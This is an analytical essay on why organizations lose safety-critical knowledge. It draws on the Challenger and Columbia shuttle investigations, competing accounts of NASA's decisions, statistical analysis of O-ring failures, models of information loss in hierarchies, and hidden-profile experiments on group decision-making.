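Vaughan cautions against judging all the reforms of 1986 by the second shuttle accident. Knowing about that accident draws attention to the changes that failed, while the accidents that other changes prevented cannot be seen. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the two disasters without a major incident.

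### The foam strike on Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle's design specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam, but tanks had done so on many flights. NASA's summary of the board's findings lists seven known losses from the same part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, in 72 missions with usable images. NASA had not known about some of them.

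The safety staff could not easily have seen this pattern in NASA's problem-reporting database, which included foam strikes only if the program had declared them "in-flight anomalies". When a big piece of foam hit one of the boosters in October 2002, managers gave the event a lower status. Because the program decided what went into the database, an overseer who searched it would have found fewer foam strikes than had occurred.

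According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*, engineers spotted the strike on film of the launch on 17 January, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. One lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the upper side of the wing. Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, to try to get pictures of the wing in orbit. The Defense Department had equipment that could take them. According to a case study by NASA (2011), formal procedures for requesting such images had existed for years, but NASA had rarely used them.

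Shuttle managers were already saying that the foam strike posed no safety issue before anyone had begun to analyze it. Over the holiday weekend, Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model could reliably handle, and the engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. NASA's engineers did not know the model well enough to check the result, so they relied on Boeing's interpretation.

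The team assessing the damage also wanted pictures, mainly because it did not know exactly where the foam had hit. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who helped lead the team, separately asked whether the crew would inspect the wing, but never received an answer. On 21 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers running the mission, told a meeting that the strike need not affect the rest of the mission, since "there is not much we can do about it".

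Managers then canceled the request from Kennedy and apologized to the Defense Department because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels". They asked the damage assessment team to show a "mandatory need" for its own request for pictures, but did not explain how. The team needed those pictures to show that the wing might be dangerously damaged. The managers expected the team, like Thiokol's engineers in 1986, to prove that the flight was unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe.

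NASA never obtained the images. On 1 February, as Columbia returned through the atmosphere, hot gas entered the damaged wing and melted its aluminum structure. The shuttle broke up over Texas, killing all seven astronauts.

During Columbia's final flight, safety representatives attended meetings of the damage assessment team, the engineering support group and the mission's managers. The representative on the damage assessment team worked for a contractor. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety representatives "simply listened and concurred". It blamed their silence on a lack of resources and technical ability independent of the shuttle program.

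That explanation is plausible, but silence is hard to interpret. A safety representative might have stayed quiet because the program paid for his office, because he had no data of his own, or because he agreed with the managers. Independent funding would help most with the first problem. For the second, the safety office would need its own engineers and laboratories. For the third, it would need someone who has not spent years hearing that foam is a maintenance problem.

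### The independent technical authority

The board wanted to take technical decisions away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, in an article by the journalist Graham Warwick. The board recommended an independent technical authority with its own money from headquarters and no responsibility for the budget or launch dates. The authority would:

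- set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them;
- decide what counted as an anomaly;
- run the hazard-reporting systems and look for trends across the whole shuttle;
- verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch.

The power to define anomalies was especially important because, before both accidents, the people responsible for the hardware had decided whether damage was unusual enough to report, and their decisions affected what everyone else knew about it. The board also recommended that the headquarters safety office take direct control of the shuttle's safety staff and get its own funding, much as the Rogers Commission had recommended 17 years earlier.

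When the board told the press that it would recommend a new safety center, NASA quickly designed one, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, before it knew the details of the recommendation. The center's staff would re-examine recurring problems that engineers had judged harmless and collect them in a common database, which could uncover a neglected pattern like the foam strikes. But when the board's report came out, NASA discovered that the board wanted a body that made the decisions, while its center could only give a second opinion. Vaughan questioned whether the center would have enough clout to overturn a long-accepted judgment about risk.

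NASA (2004) accepted the board's findings and promised to comply with its recommendations. An internal NASA review also concluded that the agency's safety and engineering organizations lacked authority and independence. Even so, Vaughan reports that the technical authority met resistance, clashed with insiders' ideas about who should be accountable, and was hard to fit into existing operations. When she wrote her 2005 chapter, the Engineering and Safety Center was running, but NASA was still setting up the authority as a separate organization. She explains why the first repair failed, but she wrote too early to judge whether the second one worked.

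### Whether an overseer can be close and independent

NASA's overseers seem to have faced a trade-off between access and independence. The safety staff at the centers worked near the engineers and could attend their meetings, but the programs they oversaw paid for them. The outside panel was freer to speak but visited too rarely to know which questions to ask. The panel still existed in February, when NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that it was about to brief Congress.

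The board thought that other organizations had largely avoided this trade-off. Naval Reactors, which oversees the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, sets limits on how crews operate their reactors. Its technical staff control the safety requirements, and program managers cannot waive them to save time or money. Senior headquarters staff also regularly take jobs in the field, so they stay familiar with the equipment. The Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

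The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, checks rockets for the US Air Force from design until after flight. It has its own laboratories and about 2,200 technical staff, and the board considered it free of schedule and cost pressure. The board cited a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches it was involved in, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum and the two groups of launches may have differed in their rockets and budgets as well as in who checked them.

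Still, both examples suggest that an overseer can work close to a program without depending on its budget. Such oversight is expensive because an overseer who can check the engineers' work needs many of the same skills and much of the same equipment, which looks like duplication when money is short. NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent in the 1990s, according to Warwick's summary of the board's report. Separate funding also cannot stop people who work together every day from adopting the same assumptions. The board worried about this at Kennedy, where quality inspectors belonged to the department that prepared the shuttles for flight.

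Independence alone would not have been enough to catch the foam problem. Before Challenger, Thiokol's engineers had written a series of increasingly worried memos that an outsider with access could have read. The board found no such series about the foam. An independent authority that only reviewed the program's paperwork would probably have been reassured. To find the problem, it would have had to count the foam strikes itself and test what foam could do to a wing panel, as the board did after the accident.

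## Was the danger hidden, or known and overruled?

Giving an overseer more evidence helps only if she failed to act because she lacked it. Several of Vaughan's critics think the people in charge at NASA knew enough before the Challenger disaster and went ahead anyway.

### A mistake made by the rules

Vaughan based her account on transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators and on NASA's own papers, of which the National Archives held more than 122,000 pages. She was surprised to find that managers and engineers had approved the earlier flights together. The same engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had described the O-ring damage as acceptable in charts they drew up themselves. This repeated joint approval is her main evidence for the normalization of deviance.

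She also argues that the Rogers Commission misread ordinary NASA practice as recklessness. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, and compared the flights to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. NASA had explained in a document from before the first flight that engineers had to decide whether the risks remaining after every precaution were tolerable. In a 1977 memo, Leon Ray wrote that making "no change" to the joint was unacceptable and listed options for improving it, but the commission reported that he had called the design itself unacceptable.

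The correction about Ray is convincing because anyone can check it against the memo. Vaughan's defense of the launch constraint is weaker. She says a constraint at NASA required an extra review before each launch, and that a waiver recorded that the review had taken place. But the managers above Marshall did not know about the constraint, so they could not give the problem extra attention.

### The House committee's disagreement

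In its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the House Committee on Science and Technology agreed with the commission that Marshall should have passed on Thiokol's worries about the cold. But it said the underlying problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top people at NASA and its contractors, not poor communication. The committee found that information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management and that engineers had recognized the problem early enough to redesign the joint. Nobody proposed grounding the shuttle. NASA kept flying and planned to fix the joint over 27 months.

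The best evidence that the danger was known and overruled is that the flights continued after the headquarters briefing of August 1985. If divided knowledge had been the main obstacle, the briefing should have changed more than it did.

Yet the committee also wrote that the technical managers "failed to understand or fully accept the seriousness of the problem", which is close to what Vaughan says. Both also describe NASA circulating so much information that people had difficulty picking out what mattered. The committee went too far in saying that the information had reached all levels, since the August briefing bypassed Arnold Aldrich's office at Johnson. The remaining disagreement is partly about what it means to know of a danger. An official who has seen the erosion figures, along with a recommendation to keep flying, knows about the damage but may not believe that it could destroy the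 shuttle.

### Deliberate choices at the top

*The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998), a review of Vaughan's book, is harsher and accuses her of turning responsible people into parts of a machine. Much of its evidence comes from the book, where Vaughan wrote that top officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system", cut back on testing and spent less on safety staff. NASA had also chosen Thiokol's booster although its design ranked last of four on engineering, and had dropped a plan for escape rockets because of their weight. Allinson argues that an agency that put safety first would have done none of this, so "mistake" is the wrong word for the result.

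He also objects to the managers' demand, on the night before the launch, that the engineers prove the flight would fail. Nobody can prove that a flight is certain to fail, so the engineers' failure to prove it was no evidence that the flight was safe. In the passage he criticizes, Vaughan says that the burden of proof shifted because Thiokol had departed from its usual support for launching. That may explain why the demand seemed natural to the people on the call, but it doesn't make the demand reasonable.

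Allinson adds that senior managers testified under oath that they would have stopped the launch if they had known of the engineers' resistance. He gives no source for this, though Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he would not have launched. The commission also thought a launch "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

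Allinson uses the testimony to show that the deaths were avoidable and that the middle managers were to blame. If the testimony is true, though, it also supports Vaughan's claim that the people with the power to stop the launch lacked a decisive fact.

Allinson has a stronger argument when he objects to the idea that the disaster was inevitable. Vaughan wrote in her book that the group was unlikely to have decided otherwise that night, but in her 2005 chapter she says that both shuttle accidents might have been prevented because their causes were systemic. The two statements are compatible if prevention had to start years before the teleconference. But Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz, the Marshall managers who telephoned Aldrich that night, could still choose what to tell him, and following a reporting rule does not show that they chose well.

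### Power and the engineers' testimony

Charles Perrow, who developed the theory of normal accidents, objected in an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book that Vaughan had replaced power with culture. In his view, managers overrode the engineers because they had the authority to, and describing their shared beliefs makes this harder to see.

The testimony of Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, the Thiokol engineers who argued against the launch, supports Perrow's view of that night. Boisjoly confirmed to the Presidential Commission that the engineers had been put in the position of proving the launch unsafe, rather than proving it safe, and said that nobody asked him to help with the final recommendation. McDonald said he had warned Marshall's managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the motor's qualified range. According to GlobalSpec,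 a trade publication, Boisjoly wrote in his notebook after the decision, "I sincerely hope that this launch does not result in a catastrophe." He wrote this before the explosion, so hindsight can't have influenced it. The note suggests that he had not changed his mind and still feared a disaster, though he did not claim to be certain of one.

Other testimony fits both views. Boisjoly said he accepted that managers had the right to decide once they had heard the engineers. Another engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but said, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything". Vaughan quotes him to show how thoroughly engineers accepted hierarchy, but Perrow could have used the same words to show the power managers held over them. In 2005 Vaughan herself faulted the commission for ignoring that power, so her later account leaves more room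 for Perrow's objection.

### Where the accounts conflict

The four accounts mostly concern different people at different times, and different evidence would count against each.

| Account | Main explanation | Where it fits best | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughan | People followed the rules and misjudged the risk, and the structure kept others from catching the error | The booster engineers and managers before 1986 | Papers showing that they privately thought the flights unsafe |
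| House committee | Managers had the facts and judged them badly | Headquarters after the August 1985 briefing | Proof that the briefing left out what made the problem urgent |
| Allinson | Leaders put cost and schedule before safety | NASA's top officials over many years | Proof that they had good reason to think the cuts harmless |
| Perrow | Managers used their power to override engineers | The night before the launch | Signs that the engineers had changed their minds |

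Many of these claims can be true together. A NASA administrator could knowingly cut the safety budget without having heard of blow-by, and an engineer working under that budget could honestly judge the O-rings safe. Critics cause confusion when they treat "management" as one person. According to *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020), Boisjoly's testimony indicated that top management at NASA and Thiokol knew of the seal problems and agreed to launch against the engineers' advice. That is true of Thiokol's senior managers. NASA's top officials had heard about the seal problems, but they told the commission that nobody had informed them of the engineers' advice.

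The accounts conflict over whether anyone broke the rules. Vaughan held that Marshall's middle managers had no duty to report the teleconference to their superiors. The House committee found that Reinartz "may have violated" NASA's review policy by not reporting the teleconference to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight. The committee also concluded that schedule and cost had ranked above flight safety. Vaughan agrees that people made compromises among schedule, cost and safety, but says they regarded these as normal engineering and didn't think they were sacrificing safety.

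### What the earlier flights could have shown

These disputes partly depend on how dangerous the launch would have looked to someone with all of NASA's records. Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, tried to find out in a 1989 paper. Its introduction, which Cherry reprints for statistics students in *Challenger*, starts with a graph of damaged rings against temperature for the seven flights with damaged joints between segments. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had three damaged rings, the warmest, at 75°F, had two, and the others had one each, so the points form a rough U, which shows why the managers had seen no pattern.

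The statisticians then added the 16 undamaged flights and used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the chance that a given ring suffers damage and *t* is the temperature of the joint, the model is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

The data determine *a* and *b*, and a negative *b* means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. The statisticians found strong evidence of a temperature effect and estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic joint failure, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F.

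The 13 percent figure is uncertain because it extends the pattern 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, but it is far higher than NASA's official estimate. According to Allinson, NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle on launch at 1 in 100,000, while Feynman estimated 1 in 100 from past performance. Better data might not have persuaded NASA to do such a calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the agency's resistance to this kind of risk analysis and quotes its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything".

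Thiokol's charts on the night before the launch fell far short of this analysis. Edward Tufte, a specialist in displaying data, calculated that they left out 92 percent of the temperature data, giving temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights. Six of the 13 charts had no figures on either temperature or O-ring damage, and six more had figures on only one of them. Tufte argued that a single graph of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch, and blamed the engineers for not drawing it.

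Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers could not have plotted ring damage against temperature because they did not know the launch temperatures, although they had tried to get them. If so, the link with cold was literally distributed knowledge, because the people who had studied the damaged rings lacked half the numbers. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but this claim is specific enough to check. It conflicts with the statisticians' introduction, which states that the data on all seven damaged flights played an important role in the discussion that night. People on the call may have mentioned temperatures that were not on the charts.

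Robison and colleagues also think Tufte's graph would have measured the wrong thing. It combined erosion, heating and blow-by into one damage score, while the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. The black grease that Boisjoly had seen after the 53°F flight covered 80 degrees of one joint's circumference and 110 degrees of another's. After the 75°F flight, the grease was light gray and covered 30 to 40 degrees. A score based on counting incidents would hide much of that difference.

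### Hindsight and the limits of knowledge

The statisticians knew which flight had failed before they chose what to analyze. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. Those who were also told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Knowing the ending also changed which facts they thought mattered. Similarly, an investigator who knows that an O-ring failed can pick out every memo about O-rings and pass over thousands about parts that worked.

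Before the accident, the evidence was mixed. Robison and colleagues note that the damage appeared in different joints and at different places around them, and that each incident seemed to have its own cause. Thiokol had also fired four test motors on the ground with O-rings at 47 to 50°F, and the seals had held. Robison and colleagues consider those tests harder on the joints than a real launch. Someone who pooled all the evidence would have had to weigh these results against the blow-by on the coldest flight.

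Still, some of the warning didn't depend on hindsight. Boisjoly suspected the cold a year before the accident, and he and his colleagues later recommended against the launch.

The sociologist John Downer took the objection further in a 2011 article that introduced the idea of an epistemic accident, which happens because engineers relied on an assumption that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be false. Tests never reproduce the real world perfectly, so engineers have to judge which differences matter, and some of those judgments will be wrong. His main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost part of its cabin roof in flight in 1988, after many small cracks joined up in a way the designers had not expected. Even a perfect organization would have some accidents of this kind, because it can't share knowledge that nobody has.

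Challenger fits Downer's idea only in part. The House committee found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint worked, but it also found that they had tested too little and had not responded adequately to warning signs. More tests could have taught them much of what they didn't know. But no one in January 1986 could have known the exact chance of failure at 31°F, even by pooling the records.

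### The counterfactual test

The same argument over whether people knew arises in other cases, including the bad mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis. To claim that divided knowledge caused a disaster, an investigator should be able to show that the pooled facts would have looked alarming beforehand. A fair version of this test has four requirements:

- She uses only facts that somebody had before the decision, without the outcome or anything learned from it.
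- She includes the reassuring facts and the rival explanations.
- She asks whether a competent reader of the whole file would have stopped or investigated, and whether the same standard would also have stopped a great many harmless projects.
- She checks whether anyone with authority had already seen the same facts together.

Sharing the file would probably not have helped if its contents would not have alarmed a competent reader. If someone in authority had already read an alarming file and gone ahead anyway, the problem was judgment or power.

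Headquarters had seen the history of O-ring erosion in August 1985 and kept flying, so that danger was not hidden. The clearest case of hidden knowledge is the engineers' objections on the night before the launch. The people who knew the rings best were alarmed, but the officials who made the final decision never heard this. The link between temperature and O-ring damage is harder to classify. A graph that included the undamaged flights would have given a careful reader good reason to wait for warmer weather, but the reader would first have had to ask about temperature and then decide how far to trust the ground tests.

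## What is lost when conclusions travel without their evidence

The engineers who objected to Challenger's launch were several levels below the officials who approved it. When a warning has to pass through several people, any of them can lose it, and together they lose a lot even if each is fairly careful.

### Loss at each level

Suppose each manager in a chain passes on a fraction *a* of the important facts he receives. If a fact must pass through *L* managers, its chance of reaching the top is *a*^*L*. With four managers who each pass on 80 percent, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent.

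Some faults can be noticed only by someone who has several clues at once. If all *k* clues have to arrive, the chance that they do falls to *a*^(*kL*). With three clues and the same four managers, that chance is about 7 percent.

Economists developed versions of this idea in the 1960s, not all of them about reports to superiors. Gordon Tullock called the problem "whispering down the lane" and thought error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. *Inside Leviathan*, by Haeffele and Hobson, applies his idea to both orders going down and updates going up. Downs's *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) also covers both directions and argues that distortions often accumulate from level to level instead of correcting themselves.

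The formula comes from Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), where it describes orders passed down a hierarchy. His *a* is the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. He also argued that data passed up the hierarchy degrade in the same way, but he made that argument in words and did not apply the formula to it.

Real reporting chains can be long. According to Brookings' *Thickening Government*, the most senior appointees in the US government formed four layers in 1960 and twelve by 1992. If a fact had to go through every layer, and each layer had an 80 percent chance of passing it on, the president's chance of hearing it would have dropped from 41 to 7 percent.

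These figures assume every manager is equally likely to drop any fact, and that losing one fact does not affect the others. Real losses can be smaller. A fact the first manager finds alarming will probably alarm the next one too, and three clues in the same report may travel together. Facts can also take more than one route. Downs thought senior officials needed duplicate channels, and ways to bypass the middle levels, to check how much distortion there was. If each of the three clues had two separate routes through four managers, the chance that all three arrived would rise from 7 to about 28 percent.

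Losses can also be larger. A summary with room for only two clues cannot contain all three. Managers may also drop bad news more readily than good, which is why Downs expected people at the top to get an "overly optimistic" picture. If each manager passes on 90 percent of the good news and 70 percent of the bad, a file that starts with equal amounts of each will be almost three-quarters good news after four managers.

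A director may not notice this happening, because she would have to learn of it from the same reports. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, added time to Williamson's model and simulated how the quality of communication changes. They argue that control eventually falls so low that a superior lacks the information to diagnose what has gone wrong. They believe every organization will reach this point, but a simulation can only show that this follows from their assumptions.

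### Four reports of "acceptable"

A danger can stay hidden even if every message arrives intact, because each message may contain a conclusion that is reasonable only when considered in isolation.

Suppose the pump company is about to sell a new model, and 1 in 100 of its new models has a dangerous fault. Four teams each notice something odd. The laboratory finds a slightly swollen seal, the test engineers record an unusual vibration, the buyers find flaws in a batch of castings, and the service staff hear that a trial pump is using too much power. Each sign is five times as likely to turn up in a faulty model as in a sound one. The company has told its teams to raise the alarm if they think the chance of a fault is above 10 percent.

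Before anyone noticed anything, the odds of a fault were 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, each team multiplies those odds by five. The new odds are 5 to 99, a probability of 5/104, or about 5 percent. That is below the alarm level, so each team reports "acceptable".

Someone who had all four findings would multiply the odds by five for each one. The odds of a fault would then be 625 to 99, or a chance of about 86 percent.

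| Findings combined | Odds of a fault | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| Two | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| Three | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| Four | 625 to 99 | 86% |

If any two of the teams had shared their evidence, the combined evidence would have crossed the alarm level. No team made a mistake or hid anything.

The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether the model is faulty or sound, seeing one sign does not make another more likely. If the vibration made the pump use more power, those two signs would count for little more than one. If all four signs had the same harmless cause, together they would still justify a figure of only about 5 percent.

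The director's four reports of "acceptable" shouldn't make her feel safer than one would, though they probably will. Suppose each sign appears in half of all faulty models and a tenth of sound ones. A team that sees its sign puts the chance of a fault at about 5 percent, and a team that doesn't puts it at about 0.6 percent. Both figures are below 10 percent, so a team will report "acceptable" whatever it finds. The director therefore learns nothing about the fault from the four reports, and her estimate should stay at 1 percent. If she assumes that "acceptable" means a team found nothing, she will calculate a chance of about 0.1 percent, when the teams' combined evidence puts it at 86 percent.

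The company could tell its teams to raise the alarm whenever they see a sign, but then at least one team would raise it for 34 percent of the company's sound models. A director who pooled all the findings and kept the 10 percent rule would stop a model only if it showed three or four signs. She would catch 31 percent of the faulty models and stop about 0.4 percent of the sound ones. Teams following the same rule separately would catch none of the faulty models.

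In this case she doesn't need the laboratory's records. Each team could write "we found something five times as likely if the pump is faulty", and she could multiply the figures herself. The summary can be short as long as it gives the strength of the evidence and not only the verdict.

### The limits of any summary

Once a team has sent only a verdict, nobody can recover the evidence by studying the verdict more closely. Information theory has an exact version of this rule, the data processing inequality. Let *F* stand for whether there is a fault, *E* for a team's evidence, and *M* for a message that the team writes using only that evidence. Then:

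I(*F*; *M*) ≤ I(*F*; *E*)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A reader can learn no more about the fault from the message than from the evidence. In the four-team example, I(*F*; *M*) is zero because every team sends the same message whether or not there is a fault.

The rule also applies to each later step, whether the reader is a NASA review board looking at a shortened chart or an AI agent working from another agent's summary. A reviewer can still add information from elsewhere, such as her own experience or the original records. She can also rewrite a message to make it easier to use, since the inequality limits only how much information the message contains.

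Reporting the strength of their evidence worked for the four teams because their findings all bore on one question that everybody knew to ask. It doesn't reveal a mismatch between two departments' records. Suppose the purchasing staff have a list of chemicals that damage the new seal, and the service staff have a list of chemicals that customers pump. Any chemical on both lists is a danger. Computer scientists call the task of checking whether two lists share an item "set disjointness".

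Suppose the catalogue contains 1,000 chemicals. The purchasing staff could send the service staff 1,000 yes-or-no answers, one for each chemical. A code with fewer answers can't distinguish all 2^1000 possible lists, because it has fewer possible messages than there are lists. At least two different lists must therefore produce the same message. Those lists differ on at least one chemical, say chlorine. If chlorine is the only chemical that customers pump, one list means danger and the other means safety, but the service staff receive the same message in both cases.

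Computer scientists have proved that even if the two sides take turns sending messages and accept a small chance of error, the amount they must communicate in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of possible items. So no short summary can work for every pair of lists.

This limit is less severe in practice than it sounds. A computer can compare two lists of 1,000 chemicals in an instant, and someone who already suspects chlorine needs to ask only one question. The limit matters most when people must compare the lists themselves, or when they write a summary before anyone knows what question it will be used to answer.

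### What people drop when they pass on a message

Measurements of real messages suggest that a single value of *a* is too simple. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked people to pass stories and arguments along a chain, and found that names and numbers were usually lost within a few retellings. People often believed they had left out only unimportant details. In one of his examples, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote from Williamson, 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous person's copy, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

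Doubts seem to be especially easy to lose. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some participants listened to a one-minute economic forecast and earned money for passing it on faithfully in a recorded voice message. The forecasts varied in what they predicted and in how reliable they sounded. Other participants listened to either an original forecast or a retelling, then stated their beliefs.

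Retelling a forecast once reduced the effect of whether it was high or low on listeners' beliefs about the predicted outcome by about 34 percent. It reduced the effect of the forecast's reliability by 91 percent. Only about a third of the retellings gave any sign of how reliable the forecast was. Retelling made weak forecasts seem stronger and strong ones seem weaker.

The people who left out the reliability remembered it and considered it as important as the forecast, but they did not think of it while they were talking. When Graeber and colleagues put a reminder on the recording screen to mention both, the gap between the two kinds of loss disappeared. This is close to what structural secrecy requires, because the doubts were lost without anyone wanting to hide them. But the participants were passing on spoken forecasts in an experiment, and an engineer who writes a report about her own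 tests has more time and more at stake.

A similar loss occurred in the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, a written document that many people reviewed. A RAND study cited by Graeber and colleagues found that the executive summary dropped several qualifiers, and that people treated the conclusions as more definite as the draft went up the chain of command.

Countable results seem to move up or down a hierarchy more easily than knowledge of how people do their jobs. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to study how managers' control passes from level to level. Control based on results passed through three levels with little loss, while control over how people did their work showed almost no consistency between levels. The study concerned supervision rather than warnings, but its findings fit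 this idea.

### What people choose not to pass on

People sometimes remember a message but decide not to pass it on. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) studied 9,765 assessments of employees' ideas at a consumer goods company with about 50,000 staff. Middle managers read each idea and sent it to their superiors if they judged it relevant beyond their own region.

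Reitzig and Maciejovsky found that managers in more hierarchical parts of a company passed fewer ideas up to their superiors. They estimate that adding one manager at the second-highest level would reduce the number of ideas passed up by roughly 10 percent. Hierarchy had no such effect on ideas that managers could handle with colleagues at their own level. Such measurements from working companies are rare. However, the data came from only three main business units, so some other difference among the units could explain the result. The managers were judging suggestions for new products and processes, and they might treat a warning about a dangerous product differently.

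Economic theory had predicted the opposite, that middle managers would be less strict and pass more ideas up if they knew superiors would recheck them. To find out what might outweigh this, Reitzig and Maciejovsky asked 60 students to play middle managers deciding which of ten ideas to send up. When students were charged money for each idea they sent, to represent the trouble of answering further questions, adding a second superior reduced the number sent by about two. Penalties for sending up a bad idea had a much smaller effect. However, the researchers had set the costs so that students would earn more by sending fewer ideas, so the experiment mainly shows that people respond to such costs, not how large the costs are in real organizations.

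Small or old studies also provide direct evidence about bad news. Reitzig and Maciejovsky cite research from the 1970s which found that people were particularly reluctant to give superiors negative information. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin surveyed 40 employees about times they had kept quiet at work, and hierarchy was a reason in 20 percent of the cases. Reitzig and Maciejovsky warn that those answers could have other causes.

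When an employee keeps quiet about a fault because she is afraid of her boss, she is withholding it deliberately, which is closer to concealment than to structural secrecy. The organization's structure still affects how often people withhold concerns. If managers must fill in three forms for every concern they forward, they will forward fewer concerns and hold back some without recognizing that they are serious.

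### Why organizations still need summaries

This doesn't mean the director should read everything. Williamson pointed out that as a company grows, an executive who is already fully occupied can learn about its new parts only by giving up detail about the old ones. The director could have fewer levels below her, but then each manager would have more people to listen to. With ten subordinates per manager, a company can run 100 workers with three levels, counting the workers. With five, it needs four levels, but each manager has more time for each person.

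A director can learn more through a hierarchy than she could alone, even if a great deal is lost on the way up. Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* describes a trade-off in which a larger organization gathers more information but transmits it less reliably. Suppose the director has time to listen to ten people, and each of 100 teams has one important fact. If she talks to ten teams herself, she learns ten facts. If she talks to ten managers who have each listened to ten different teams and pass on 80 percent of what they hear, she learns 80.

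The managers also give her a better chance of finding a fault when it takes three clues to find it. If three different teams each hold one clue, her managers will pass her all three about 51 percent of the time. If she instead visited ten teams at random, her chance of reaching all three teams would be less than 1 in 1,000.

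## Why groups fail to pool what their members know

Since the 1980s, psychologists have found that people who sit together, want the same outcome and have time to talk often still leave the decisive facts out of their decision. Putting the people who hold the clues in one room can keep facts from being lost as reports pass through managers, but the group may still overlook those facts.

### A trap made of true facts

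Researchers study how groups pool information with a task called a hidden profile. The facts everyone holds favor a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining facts that members hold separately. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example in which three people choose between options A and B. There are seven reasons to choose A and four to choose B, all equally convincing.

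| Member | Reasons for A | Reasons for B | Option that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | A |

Psychologists call a fact "shared" if every member knows it before the discussion and "unshared" if only one does. In this example, all the reasons for B are shared, while six of the seven reasons for A are unshared. X, Y and Z can each count their reasons correctly and still prefer B, so they would vote unanimously for the wrong option. If they told each other everything, each would learn four new reasons for A and none for B.

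To see whether real groups would do this, Stasser and Titus asked university students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Sixteen items described each candidate, including hobbies, grades and views on dormitory rules. Other students had rated the items beforehand. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four good and four bad, and the rest were neutral. The students read their information sheets, privately named a favorite and handed the sheets back. Then they met in groups of four to decide.

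Some groups got complete sheets. In a second set, each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. In a third set, the sheets hid A's strengths in the same way but led half the members to favor B and the other half to favor C. In every group, the four sheets together contained all the facts.

| What the sheets contained | Students who preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A |
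|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 83% of 18 |
| Partial facts favoring B | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Partial facts favoring B for half the members and C for the rest | 21% | 12% of 17 |

The students had no reason to hide anything, and the researchers had warned them that other members might have information they lacked. But when the sheets favored B, discussion raised B's support from 61 to 75 percent of the students. Seven groups with partial sheets chose A, and each included at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

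"Best" here means only having the most points in its favor. A student could reasonably care more about one dormitory rule than about three hobbies, and a third of the students who saw all the information preferred B or C. But the researchers assigned students to the conditions at random, so differences in taste can't explain a gap as large as the one between 83 percent and the other two figures.

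Later experiments found the same pattern. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study that cites the meta-analysis. Researchers have since given hidden-profile tasks to language models.

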